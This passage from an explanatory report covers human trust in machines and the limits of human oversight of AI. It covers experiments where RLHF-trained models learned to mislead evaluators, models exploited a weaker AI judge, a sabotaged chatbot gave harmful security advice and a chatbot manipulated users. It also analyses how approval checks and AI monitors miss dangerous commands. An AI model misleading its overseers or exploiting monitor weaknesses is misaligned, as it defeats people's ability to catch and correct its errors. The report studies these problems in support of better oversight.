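Accepting a bad offer is different from believing a false claim, because the passenger can see that the price has tripled. These experiments are therefore better evidence about resentment than about deception. Seeing no intentions in a machine may also disadvantage whoever deploys it, because people who don't blame the machine for a bad offer may not feel they owe it anything either. That would fit the debt-collection results.

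### Confiding in a virtual interviewer

A 1996 meta-analysis by Weisband and Kiesler found that people disclosed more on computerised forms than in traditional assessments, especially about illegal, unethical or stigmatised behaviour. Because forms can't hold a conversation, researchers have also tested animated interviewers.

In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues recruited 239 people for a health-screening interview with an animated character on a screen. The character asked about things like sleep, nodded and offered sympathy. The researchers told some participants that a computer program controlled it, and others that it was "like a puppet", operated by a person in another room who was watching and listening. Separately, they varied whether a program or a person really controlled it.

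| Average score after the interview | Told a computer controlled it | Told a person controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear that the interviewer would think badly of them | 16.5 | 18.6 |
| Attempts to make a good impression | 56.3 | 59.8 |

Both differences are modest, with a Cohen's d of about 0.4. The paper gives 0.75 for the first, but its averages and test result imply about 0.4. The second is of borderline statistical significance. Who actually controlled the character had no detectable effect on either score, so the differences come from what participants were told. The researchers excluded about 64 people who, when asked afterwards who controlled the character, didn't give the answer they had been told, so the people who remained in the two groups may have differed from the start.

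These scores come from questionnaires, so they don't show that anyone revealed more. But Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* reports that the journal version of the research also found that people disclosed information more openly when they thought they were talking only to a computer.

Later results are mixed. Pickard and Roster (2020) asked 158 students sensitive questions through a human interviewer, a virtual one with a face, or an audio-only computer system. Students disclosed the most to the audio system, and about as much to the virtual interviewer as to the human. Pickard and Roster suggest that seeing a human face is enough to inhibit people. But with about 50 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference as small as the one Gratch's team found.

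Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017) found in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* that soldiers back from Afghanistan reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress to a virtual interviewer than on either the military's official questionnaire, which goes on their record, or an anonymous computer version of it. Nobody was judging them on the anonymous version either, so the researchers credit the interviewer's ability to build rapport. But only 24 soldiers provided usable data, they always completed the anonymous form before the interview, and the interviewer worded the questions slightly differently. A second, larger sample showed a similar difference, but it was not statistically significant. Neither study included a human interviewer.

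People may confide in machines more because they don't feel judged than because of what they assume about the machine's motives. They feel safe because nobody seems to be listening, which also makes it easier to lie to a machine. They may feel this way even if they know that someone will see their answers later. Gratch and colleagues describe a survey method in which people write their answers on a separate sheet and seal it in an envelope. They know that somebody will eventually read the sheet, yet they answer more honestly than when they tell the interviewer directly. People who know that a company stores their chatbot conversations may confide in the chatbot for the same reason, which would be useful to a company or criminal that wants the information.

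### Avoiding a biased human

A machine's apparent lack of motives should appeal most to people who expect a human to be biased against them. Pethig and Kroenung (2022) tested this in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?* by having women choose between an algorithm and a human evaluator, who was a man for some participants and a woman for others.

In the first experiment, unemployed women chose who would assess their chances of finding a job within six months. They expected a 50-cent bonus if they got a better assessment than another participant. In the second, women imagined applying for their dream job. The table shows the share who chose the algorithm:

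| Participants | When the human was a man | When the human was a woman |
|---|---|---|
| 76 unemployed women | 66% | 39% |
| 164 women imagining a job application | 46% | 25% |

The second result needs some caution. In their planned sample, Pethig and Kroenung found a smaller gap (44% against 31%) that wasn't significant. They then recruited 200 more people and disclosed this in the paper. Adding participants after a disappointing result makes a false positive more likely, but the final p-value of 0.004 is low enough that the finding probably isn't just a product of the extra recruitment.

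The effect was weaker in a third experiment, in which 288 women imagined applying for a new role at their company. On a scale from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), they averaged 3.52 when the human was a man and 3.02 when it was a woman. That difference was barely significant (p = 0.0498). The women also tended to see the algorithm as more objective than a man but not more objective than a woman, though this difference fell just short of significance.

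In the two imagined situations, people generally still preferred a human. In the second experiment, only a third of all participants, men included, chose the algorithm, and slightly more than half of the women choosing between the algorithm and a man chose the man. The first experiment was the only one in which most women with this choice picked the algorithm, and there they expected the assessment to decide a real bonus.

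An algorithm can also be biased without having any motive. Pethig and Kroenung cite Amazon's tool for screening job applications, which the company reportedly abandoned after the tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's". If a woman chooses an algorithm to avoid a sexist manager, the algorithm could have been trained on that manager's past decisions.

### A friendly chatbot with bad medical advice

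People also have negative beliefs about machines, and these beliefs could protect them. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar describe a "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgments and can't detect emotions. Someone who believes this may doubt a chatbot's advice even if they don't think it has a reason to lie. Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational style weakens this belief.

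Researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose one question from a list and got a false answer, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether the assistant was more or less conversational, then asked people how credible they found it.

People trusted the more conversational assistant more and were less inclined to see it as a mere machine, even when its claims were absurd, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). They found claims such as ginger beating chemotherapy more credible from a chattier assistant, though that doesn't mean most people believed them. The experiment randomly assigned the assistant's style but not people's belief that it was a mere machine, so it is stronger evidence that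 style raises trust than that it does so by weakening that belief.

Liao and Sundar also randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the assistant:

| Version | What people saw |
|---|---|
| No check | Only the answer |
| Warning | A small icon saying that the information might be wrong |
| Required check | A button they had to click before continuing |
| Optional check | A button they could click if they wanted to |

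The buttons let people check whether evidence supported the answer. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and the warning icon alone did not lower it. When checking was optional, nearly half of the participants checked.

The required check is the better test of the tool because everyone who had it was supposed to click. With the optional check, the people who clicked may have been more suspicious to begin with, and those who most needed to check may have been the least likely to. The participants also thought they were testing a new product, so ordinary users might check less often. Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether the button helps people tell true answers from false ones or just makes them trust the assistant less.

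This experiment had no human adviser, and nobody profited from the false answers, so it doesn't show that people trust a machine because they think it has no motives. But it suggests that a chatbot might benefit from seeming both human and mechanical. A warm, conversational style could remove the suspicion that it doesn't understand people, while they still assume it has nothing to gain.

In experiments by Garvey's team, human features made people see more intention behind an AI's offers, so a chatbot that seems too human might also start to seem selfish. But listeners may not see it that way until they notice a conflict of interest, which false health advice doesn't reveal.

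### Do people suspect the owner?

Even if people are right that machines have no motives, a machine's advice can still be biased, because the people who control it may have motives of their own. A taxi driver, for example, can tamper with a meter to overcharge passengers. Aaron Garvey told TV20 Detroit that consumers should remember that a person in the background is responsible for the offer. Sundar warned that people who run machines could exploit users' trust in the machines, such as by stealing personal information.

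People can apply their suspicion of an owner to a machine. Gamblers, for example, know that a slot machine is biased towards the casino. But the investors with the bank's chatbot knew only that the bank had a stake, and this didn't make them warier. Perhaps people don't readily work out a machine's bias from its owner's interests.

People also judge an owner by its machines. *When the Automated fire Backfires* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that using algorithms for personnel decisions can make consumers think a company is less ethical. This disapproval is different from doubting a machine's statements because of the company's interests.

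Seeming to have no motives probably helps a machine mainly when people are suspicious of the human alternative. In the labelling experiments, an AI label usually made little difference to how persuasive the same words were, or made them less persuasive. This suggests that the assumption that machines have no motives is not a major reason people follow them. One exception was the study in which people were more receptive to an AI than to influencers and advocacy groups, whose agendas are obvious. The women who preferred an algorithm to a male evaluator fit the same pattern.

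That could have given the chatbots an advantage over the advisers on commission in the fund experiment. To find out, researchers could give human and machine advisers the same words and tell only some participants that the adviser's employer profits from their choice. If people excuse machines, telling them should reduce compliance with the human more than with the machine.

People may find it harder to keep an owner's interests in mind when they use a general-purpose chatbot. A slot machine does only one thing, and people know who profits from it. A chatbot might help someone with a cover letter, where its owner has no stake in the answer. Later it might recommend a mattress, where a sponsor does have a stake, and it can sound the same both times.

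## Do people notice when an AI is wrong or working against them?

People who never ask whom a chatbot serves may still notice when it is wrong, and human oversight of AI depends on their noticing. The quiz in which Claude and paid humans argued for right and wrong answers gives a rough measure of how well people notice errors. Liu and colleagues report how often quiz takers followed each partner. The table uses these rates to calculate sensitivity (d'), which is how well people told right answers from wrong ones, and the criterion (c), which is negative when people agree readily.

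| Partner | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (quiz taken alone) | 70.2% | 29.8% | 1.06 | 0.00 |
| Paid human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 1.42 | −0.33 |
| Claude | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.31 | −0.55 |

For Claude, z(88.6%) is 1.206 and z(45.7%) is −0.108. The sensitivity is the first value minus the second, 1.31, and the criterion is minus half their sum, −0.55.

The top row shows people who took the quiz alone, scored as if they had a partner they couldn't hear. They would have agreed with a correct partner 70.2% of the time, because they got 70.2% of the answers right on their own. Most of the sensitivity in the other rows therefore comes from what people already knew.

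Compared with a human partner, Claude mainly made people readier to agree. If their criterion had moved to −0.55 while their sensitivity stayed at 1.42, they would have followed about 44% of the wrong answers, so the change in criterion explains about 8 points of the 10-point increase from 35.4% to 45.7%. People were also slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones with Claude, but this difference may not be real, because it almost disappears when the forecasting questions are excluded.

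These figures are illustrative because they come from group averages. Each quiz taker answered only about five questions of each kind, too few to calculate a reliable score for one person. People also varied in how often they followed Claude, with some doing so on every question and others on only one in ten. Averaging people with very different thresholds tends to make their sensitivity look lower than it is.

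### Learning to doubt Claude

Claude's lead over human partners shrank during the quiz because quiz takers became more sceptical of it. The same happened with DeepSeek, which began about 7 points above the human level and lost 0.8 points per question.

The decline in compliance came mainly from Claude's wrong answers. If compliance fell steadily, by 1.6 percentage points per question for wrong answers and a statistically insignificant 0.45 points for right ones, people went from following 53% of Claude's wrong answers on the first question to 39% on the tenth, and from 91% of its right answers to 87%. They would then have become less inclined to follow Claude overall (criterion from −0.69 to −0.41) and slightly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones (d' from 1.25 to 1.40), ending close to the figures for human partners.

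Catching Claude in an error seems to have made people less likely to comply with it. In the exploratory analysis by Liu and colleagues, compliance with Claude dropped by about 12 points after people had confidently resisted one of its wrong answers, but barely changed after they did the same with a human partner. People who catch a partner's errors may be more sceptical to begin with, but that should apply to both kinds of partner, so it doesn't easily explain why compliance dropped only with Claude.

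Compliance with Claude fell to about 60%, almost exactly where compliance with humans had been all along. People seem to have lost their extra trust in Claude without becoming more suspicious of it than of a person.

People adjusted within ten questions and without training, which is encouraging for oversight. But Claude was arguing for the wrong answer about half the time, and people could catch it only when they already knew the right answer. An overseer may see only one error in twenty answers, often on subjects they know less about than the AI does.

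Doubt also leads people to reject more correct answers when the AI is usually right. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers and 950 are correct. A reviewer who behaves like a quiz taker on the first question accepts 26 of the 50 wrong answers and rejects 89 correct ones. A reviewer who behaves like a quiz taker on the tenth question accepts 19 wrong answers and rejects 127 correct ones. The second reviewer catches 7 more errors but rejects 38 more correct answers, which is probably worth it for drug doses but not for film recommendations.

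### A chatbot that turns bad

An attacker who takes over a chatbot benefits from the trust its earlier good advice built. Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, recreated this situation in a laboratory with 15 people who weren't security professionals. Each used a chatbot to secure a Windows computer for working from home, supposedly to test how useful the chatbot was. Its advice was mostly sound for the first three tasks. Before the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a version they had trained to give harmful advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters.

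Participants completed 16 of the 30 sabotaged tasks using the bad advice, and 12 of the 15 people followed at least some of it. Many noticed a problem. Lit and colleagues classed participants as trusting the unsabotaged chatbot in 34 of 42 tasks, but the sabotaged one in only 11 of 28. Participants thought the sabotaged chatbot was giving poor advice, but none reported suspecting that someone had tampered with it, and some still called it helpful at the end.

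Some people followed advice they distrusted because they didn't know what else to do. One had little confidence in the firewall instructions but followed them because he or she had never configured a firewall. Another complained that the chatbot gave no good reasons for its password advice, then made a password from a person's name and a pet's name.

People were best at spotting bad advice when they could picture the danger. Five of the six people told to turn off the automatic screen lock distrusted the chatbot, because the risk of leaving a work computer unlocked is obvious. But four of six trusted its suggestion to run several antivirus programs at once, which can cause problems but sounds safer than running one.

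Participants also judged the advice partly by whether the chatbot's directions matched what they saw on the screen, though an attacker can easily get such details right. One participant raised their trust rating on the task where the chatbot told them to disable the screen lock, apparently because it had correctly said where to find the setting.

The setting encouraged obedience. Participants were instructed to act on the chatbot's advice, had a researcher present, and couldn't search the internet. An employee setting up a company laptop might feel similar pressure, but could ask a colleague. With 15 people and no human adviser for comparison, the experiment can't show how common this behaviour is or whether people would have been warier of a bad human technician.

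### Training an AI on human approval

An AI can become more misleading without anyone intending it. Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training rewards the first model for answers with high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve answers that only look right, the model may learn to produce more of them.

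*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice when an AI is wrong, using two small, now very old models. One answered questions about long passages and the other wrote programs. Experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

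| Task and what training rewarded | Wrong answers approved, before and after training | Rise in all approvals, in points | Rise in evaluators' errors, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, predicted ratings of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 6.0 | 15.6 |
| Reading, predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% → 70.2% | 9.4 | 7.4 |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14.3 | 14.4 |

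The models' accuracy hardly changed. In the programming task, approvals and errors rose by almost the same amount, as would happen if nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. In the first reading task, errors rose by more than approvals, so people must also have rejected more of the correct answers. They ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

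In the quiz, Claude mostly made people readier to agree, whereas these evaluators became much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, so more suspicion wouldn't have helped them much. They were still making an effort, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540).

Training made the models' errors harder to notice. Before training, the models often supported wrong answers with arguments that contradicted themselves. Afterwards, their arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. Their wrong programs also became harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote, whereas before training they typically failed the first one.

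The time limits probably made the evaluators easier to mislead, and the result may not apply to today's models, whose developers also use many other training signals. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for actual correctness, it misled people far less often. Later research has mostly replaced the human rater with an AI. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment in which models trained to persuade a weaker AI judge became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

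### One AI adviser or two opponents

Several experiments have tested whether people judge an AI more accurately when a second AI argues against it. For comparison, they usually include a single adviser who must argue for an assigned answer, which is right half the time. This setup resembles the quiz, except that the person's main task is to work out whether the adviser is telling the truth.

The early experiments used questions about science fiction stories that only the advisers could read. The advisers could show the judge short quotations, which the software checked against the text. In Michael, Mahdi and colleagues' *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two humans and 74% of the time with a single human adviser. When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, there was no clear difference between debate (78%) and a single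 adviser (80%).

Judges were much better at catching GPT-4 in a lie than at catching a person. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled them 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were right 74% of the time when GPT-4 told the truth, which was less often than when it lied. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied clumsily enough for judges to notice, and that judges still had some doubts when it was honest. The human liars were mostly competitive debaters, and there were only 76 conversations with GPT-4 as the single adviser. The quiz results suggest that later models soon became better at lying.

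Within months, a stronger setup got better results from debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one. Human judges scored 60% unaided, 78% with a single AI adviser and 88% after a debate. When AI models were the judges, they became less accurate as a single adviser became more persuasive, but more accurate as both debaters did. The added skill seems to have helped the debater arguing for the correct answer more than the opponent.

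The checked quotations probably mattered a lot. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Most real disputes have no tool for checking quotations, and people often enter them already holding opinions.

Judges with opinions of their own did worse. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single GPT-4o adviser.

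Many judges changed their answers, even though that overall change was small. They did respond to the truth, switching 75% of the time when the AI adviser correctly argued against a wrong answer, but they also gave up correct answers 51% of the time when it argued against those. Judges with mainstream views gave up even more of their correct answers (about 60%). They may have been more impressed by the scientific sources that the AI cited.

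The newest experiment, by Carro and colleagues, used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and took little-known scientific and technological developments as its topics. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the people in each started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

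This result is only modest evidence for debate, though Carro and colleagues present it as support. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve, and it finished only slightly above 50%, at 57.6%. The other group finished at 48.8%. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, so the difference between the final scores could easily be due to chance.

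Their confidence was more informative. People who judged a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, answered correctly 61% of the time, while those who were at least 75% confident did so 74% of the time. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers in a vote that gave more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy.

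Debate may also depend on the debaters knowing something the judge doesn't. According to Carro and colleagues' review of the field, debate doesn't consistently beat answering directly when the judge has the same information as the debaters.

### Checking an AI that is usually right

People consult AI because it is usually right, so an adviser who is wrong half the time is a poor model of everyday AI. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used an adviser that was usually right. In the study, 192 people each answered four difficult questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They could question GPT-3.5, knowing that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". The researchers had already put the questions to GPT-3.5 directly, and it had answered three of each person's four correctly.

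The conversations raised people's accuracy from 55% to 71%, which was still below the 75% they would have scored by accepting all of the model's original answers. They lost more accuracy by rejecting right answers than they gained by catching errors.

Each of the 192 people faced one question that the model had originally got wrong, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer. In 20 of those cases, the model had changed its mind during the conversation and supported the right answer itself. In another 40, about a fifth of the 192, people spotted contradictions in what the model told them or worked out the answer by asking in different ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions wouldn't work on a model that lies competently or is consistently mistaken.

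Half of the participants had first read arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall.

More time and internet access didn't solve the problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. GPT-4 gave them an answer and an explanation, which were again right 75% of the time. After their research, they were more confident in the model's answers, even when those were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute such results partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A person who has read a fluent explanation may look up the facts it mentions, find them and miss the flaw in the reasoning.

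Earlier results were more encouraging. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model did better than the people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people may have succeeded by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't.

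Experts miss many errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, after researchers had planted errors in some of the assessments. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. But they seldom revised their own ratings, whether the AI was right (17% of ratings) or wrong (21%), so missing an error didn't necessarily change their own judgment.

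The same calculation as for the quiz gives a rough comparison of how people handled a single AI in five experiments:

| Experiment | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on short stories (Michael and colleagues) | 74% | 13% | 1.77 | 0.24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the quiz (Liu and colleagues) | 89% | 46% | 1.31 | −0.55 |
| AI assessments of teaching videos (*EduPanel*) | 90% | 56% | 1.13 | −0.72 |
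| GPT-4o on COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | 84% | 63% | 0.67 | −0.66 |
| GPT-3.5 on law, medicine and Lojban (Recchia and colleagues) | 82% | 63% | 0.60 | −0.62 |

The order of the rows means little, because the experiments used different questions, people and models. But in every experiment except the oldest, people leaned towards accepting what the AI told them, and they accepted between 46% and 63% of its wrong answers.

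Only two of the five experiments included humans in the same role, and their results conflict. In the quiz, people were worse at resisting Claude's wrong answers than a paid amateur's, but in the other experiment they were much better at resisting GPT-4's than a skilled debater's. The quiz is probably the better guide because it used a newer model and many more people, but no experiment described here compared a current model with skilled human liars.

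Mistakes also get past qualified people at work. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, describes a court filing that cited cases that didn't exist. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court noticed, and the court relied on the invented cases in an order that was later overturned on appeal. Peer reviewers at leading conferences have likewise accepted papers with made-up references. These examples don't show how often checking fails, because nobody counts the errors that lawyers and reviewers catch. But anyone can look up a citation, so these people probably had the skill to spot the mistakes and just didn't check.

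## Which oversight designs rely on human doubt, and what could replace it?

How oversight fails depends on what the arrangement asks of the overseer and how the AI addresses them:

| Arrangement | What the overseer sees from the AI | What happens if they believe it too readily |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an agent's actions | A request to run a command or send a message | A harmful action goes ahead, perhaps irreversibly |
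| Reviewing recommendations | A recommendation, usually with reasons | Someone gets the wrong loan decision or treatment |
| Grading answers used in training | The answer itself | The model learns to repeat the error |
| Judging a debate | Opposing arguments from two AIs | The more persuasive side wins even when it is wrong |

An AI agent carries out tasks by itself, such as editing files. Its requests for approval are often just a line of code, so the main danger is that nobody reads them. Recommendations and graded answers are more likely to persuade people, because they come with arguments in their favor. In a debate, the opposing AI raises some of the doubts that judges would otherwise have to raise themselves, and this helped judges in several experiments.

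Graders' mistakes probably affect the most people. A reviewer who wrongly approves a loan affects one applicant, but experiments by Wen's team suggest that graders who keep approving a certain kind of bad answer can teach a model to give it to everyone.

### Approving almost everything

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they can be critical when they have something substantial to read. But many have stopped looking at individual requests, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", and a quarter of interactive sessions start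 with the permission checks switched off.

To measure how often people miss dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and swapped one permission request in each session for a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while an automated check that uses an AI model to review each action blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

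Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since customers can leave its agents running longer if nobody has to approve each step. The testers may also have been less careful than usual, because a mistake in the test environment couldn't damage anything of their own. But 13.6% is so low that they could have caught three times as many dangerous commands and still missed most of them.

Anthropic made the automated check the default for many customers in August 2026, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This division of work could succeed if people pay more attention when they have fewer things to approve, and the rejection rate for plans is some evidence that they do. But the automated check may also block some actions unnecessarily. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses the tool, about 10% of sessions include at least one blocked action.

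### A law that names automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it was well known in aviation long before LLMs. They believe the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and it names only this one.

Article 14 addresses the bias in "high-risk" AI, such as systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the companies that develop these systems must enable overseers to understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. The companies must also enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely on the output too much.

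These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start for many systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. They were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

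The law requires developers to make overseers aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this duty is misplaced, or at least that it shouldn't fall on developers alone, because the bias also depends on workload, tiredness and training, which the organisation using the system controls. That organisation must choose competent overseers, but Article 14 doesn't require it to make them aware of the bias. A developer might treat a notice in the manual as enough to meet its own duty.

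The duty will also be hard to enforce. A single bad decision can't show that an overseer was biased, and for many decisions nobody knows what the right answer was. Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that a developer that wants to be safe could design its system to make overseers doubt everything, harming the people whose correct decisions get overturned. They suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk because they would rather tolerate human mistakes than let machines decide.

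Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and raised a broader objection to rules of this kind. The evidence suggests that people can't do what these policies ask. They defer to bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm, they often make the outcome worse. Green argues that the rules therefore create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility for harm onto the person who signed off.

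Green's survey predates the spread of LLM chatbots. Many of the algorithms it covers only produce a score. Overseers of an LLM have the added problem that the system can generate counterarguments to their objections.

### What a second reviewer adds

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their face or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

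In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, people followed wrong advice 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% when a paid human did. At those rates, a single reviewer would accept about 23 of 50 wrong recommendations if an AI argued for them and about 18 if a human did.

If two reviewers both have to approve each recommendation, the share of errors that gets past both is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

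where p is the share that gets past one reviewer and r is the correlation between their mistakes. If the mistakes are unrelated, r is 0 and about 10 of the 50 errors get through. If the same argument sways both reviewers every time, r is 1 and the second reviewer catches nothing. The table also counts the good recommendations that reviewers reject, using the quiz's figures for right advice (88.6% followed after Claude, 85.1% after a human):

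| Who reviews | Errors let through, out of 50 | Good recommendations rejected, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| One person, after a human's argument | 18 | 141 |
| One person, after the AI's argument | 23 | 108 |
| Two people, after the AI's argument, unrelated mistakes | 10 | 204 |
| Two people, correlation of 0.5 | 17 | 156 |
| Two people, identical mistakes | 23 | 108 |

The reviewer who hears the AI lets through five more errors but rejects 33 fewer good recommendations. That is worse overall only if letting an error through does more than about 6.6 times as much harm as rejecting a good recommendation.

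The published counts from Anthropic's test provide rare data on how much the mistakes of two checks overlap. The automated check missed 116 of the dangerous commands. The testers would have rejected about 16 of those if their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, but they rejected only 6. So the two checks tended to miss the same commands, even though one was human and the other was software. The mistakes of two people who have read the same persuasive explanation may well overlap more.

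The quiz's rates won't carry over directly to a real workplace. Quiz takers weren't allowed to search the web and had only a few minutes per question, so a professional should catch more errors. Claude was also trying to mislead, whereas an ordinary AI error may come with a weaker argument.

But quiz takers saw errors far more often than most overseers do. A reviewer who has seen 19 good recommendations in a row has less reason to check the twentieth closely. If reviewers caught errors at the rate of Anthropic's testers, about 43 of the 50 would get through. The quiz also offered only two answers to each question, while a real reviewer may have to notice that the right option is missing from the list.

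### Making people think first

One remedy is to make people form their own view before they can accept the AI's. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a term from medicine, where it includes checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants saw photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI helped them, and it identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants had to decide before seeing its suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others saw it only if they clicked a button. Two further groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and another group had no AI. The table shows how they did at finding the ingredient:

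| | No AI | AI's suggestion shown immediately | AI with a forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced reliance on the AI's wrong suggestions, but people using them still did far worse on questions where the AI was wrong than people with no AI. The three designs worked about equally well, so the experiment gives no particular reason to prefer having people decide first over a simple delay.

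Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the forcing designs also made people reject some good advice. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the averages imply that when a suggestion was correct, people were right about 72% of the time if they saw it immediately and about 67% of the time with a forcing design. If those rates held for an AI that was right 95% of the time, the forcing designs would lower overall accuracy from about 69% to 65%. These estimates are rough, and the drop from 72% to 67% may not be real, but forcing designs clearly make more sense when the AI is often wrong or its errors are serious.

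People also tended to like the more protective designs less. Buçinca and colleagues found that participants who did better when the AI was wrong gave the system lower trust ratings and were less keen to use it again. On the full task of finding and replacing the ingredient, the designs clearly helped only people who enjoy effortful thinking. An employer can make the pause compulsory, but waiting 30 seconds for each of 1,000 recommendations adds more than eight hours of work.

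Later results are mixed. Raees and Papangelis list forcing designs and second opinions among the measures that have helped people rely on AI appropriately. But *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can overload people and worsen their performance.

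It may be better to interrupt people only when they seem too trusting. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), making people consider the AI's advice closely when their trust was high improved their decisions, but showing an "AI is thinking" message for 10 seconds when their trust was low did not. Interrupting only people who seem too trusting would avoid most of the delay, but the system has to know how much each person trusts it, and asking them repeatedly is also an interruption.

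People who decide first may also treat the AI's agreement as proof. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI's recommendations more when these matched their own judgment. If the psychologist and the AI make the same mistake, the AI's agreement makes it harder to correct.

### Warnings and training

Article 14 relies on awareness, but the best test of it here gives that approach little support. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer them ten times. For example, it recommended a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than one nearby, and it suggested including clients' names in the presentation. For some of the groups, a separate program, shown as a cartoon dog, watched the conversation.

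People with no protection went along with the chatbot 71.7% of the time. This fell to 53.7% when the dog barked and showed a short warning at the moment of manipulation. When people also had to write a reply to the warning before continuing, the rate was 63.0%, which wasn't significantly different from either figure. Briefing people about manipulative tactics beforehand, the closest equivalent to awareness training, didn't significantly reduce compliance. But each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, and the briefing results were close to significant.

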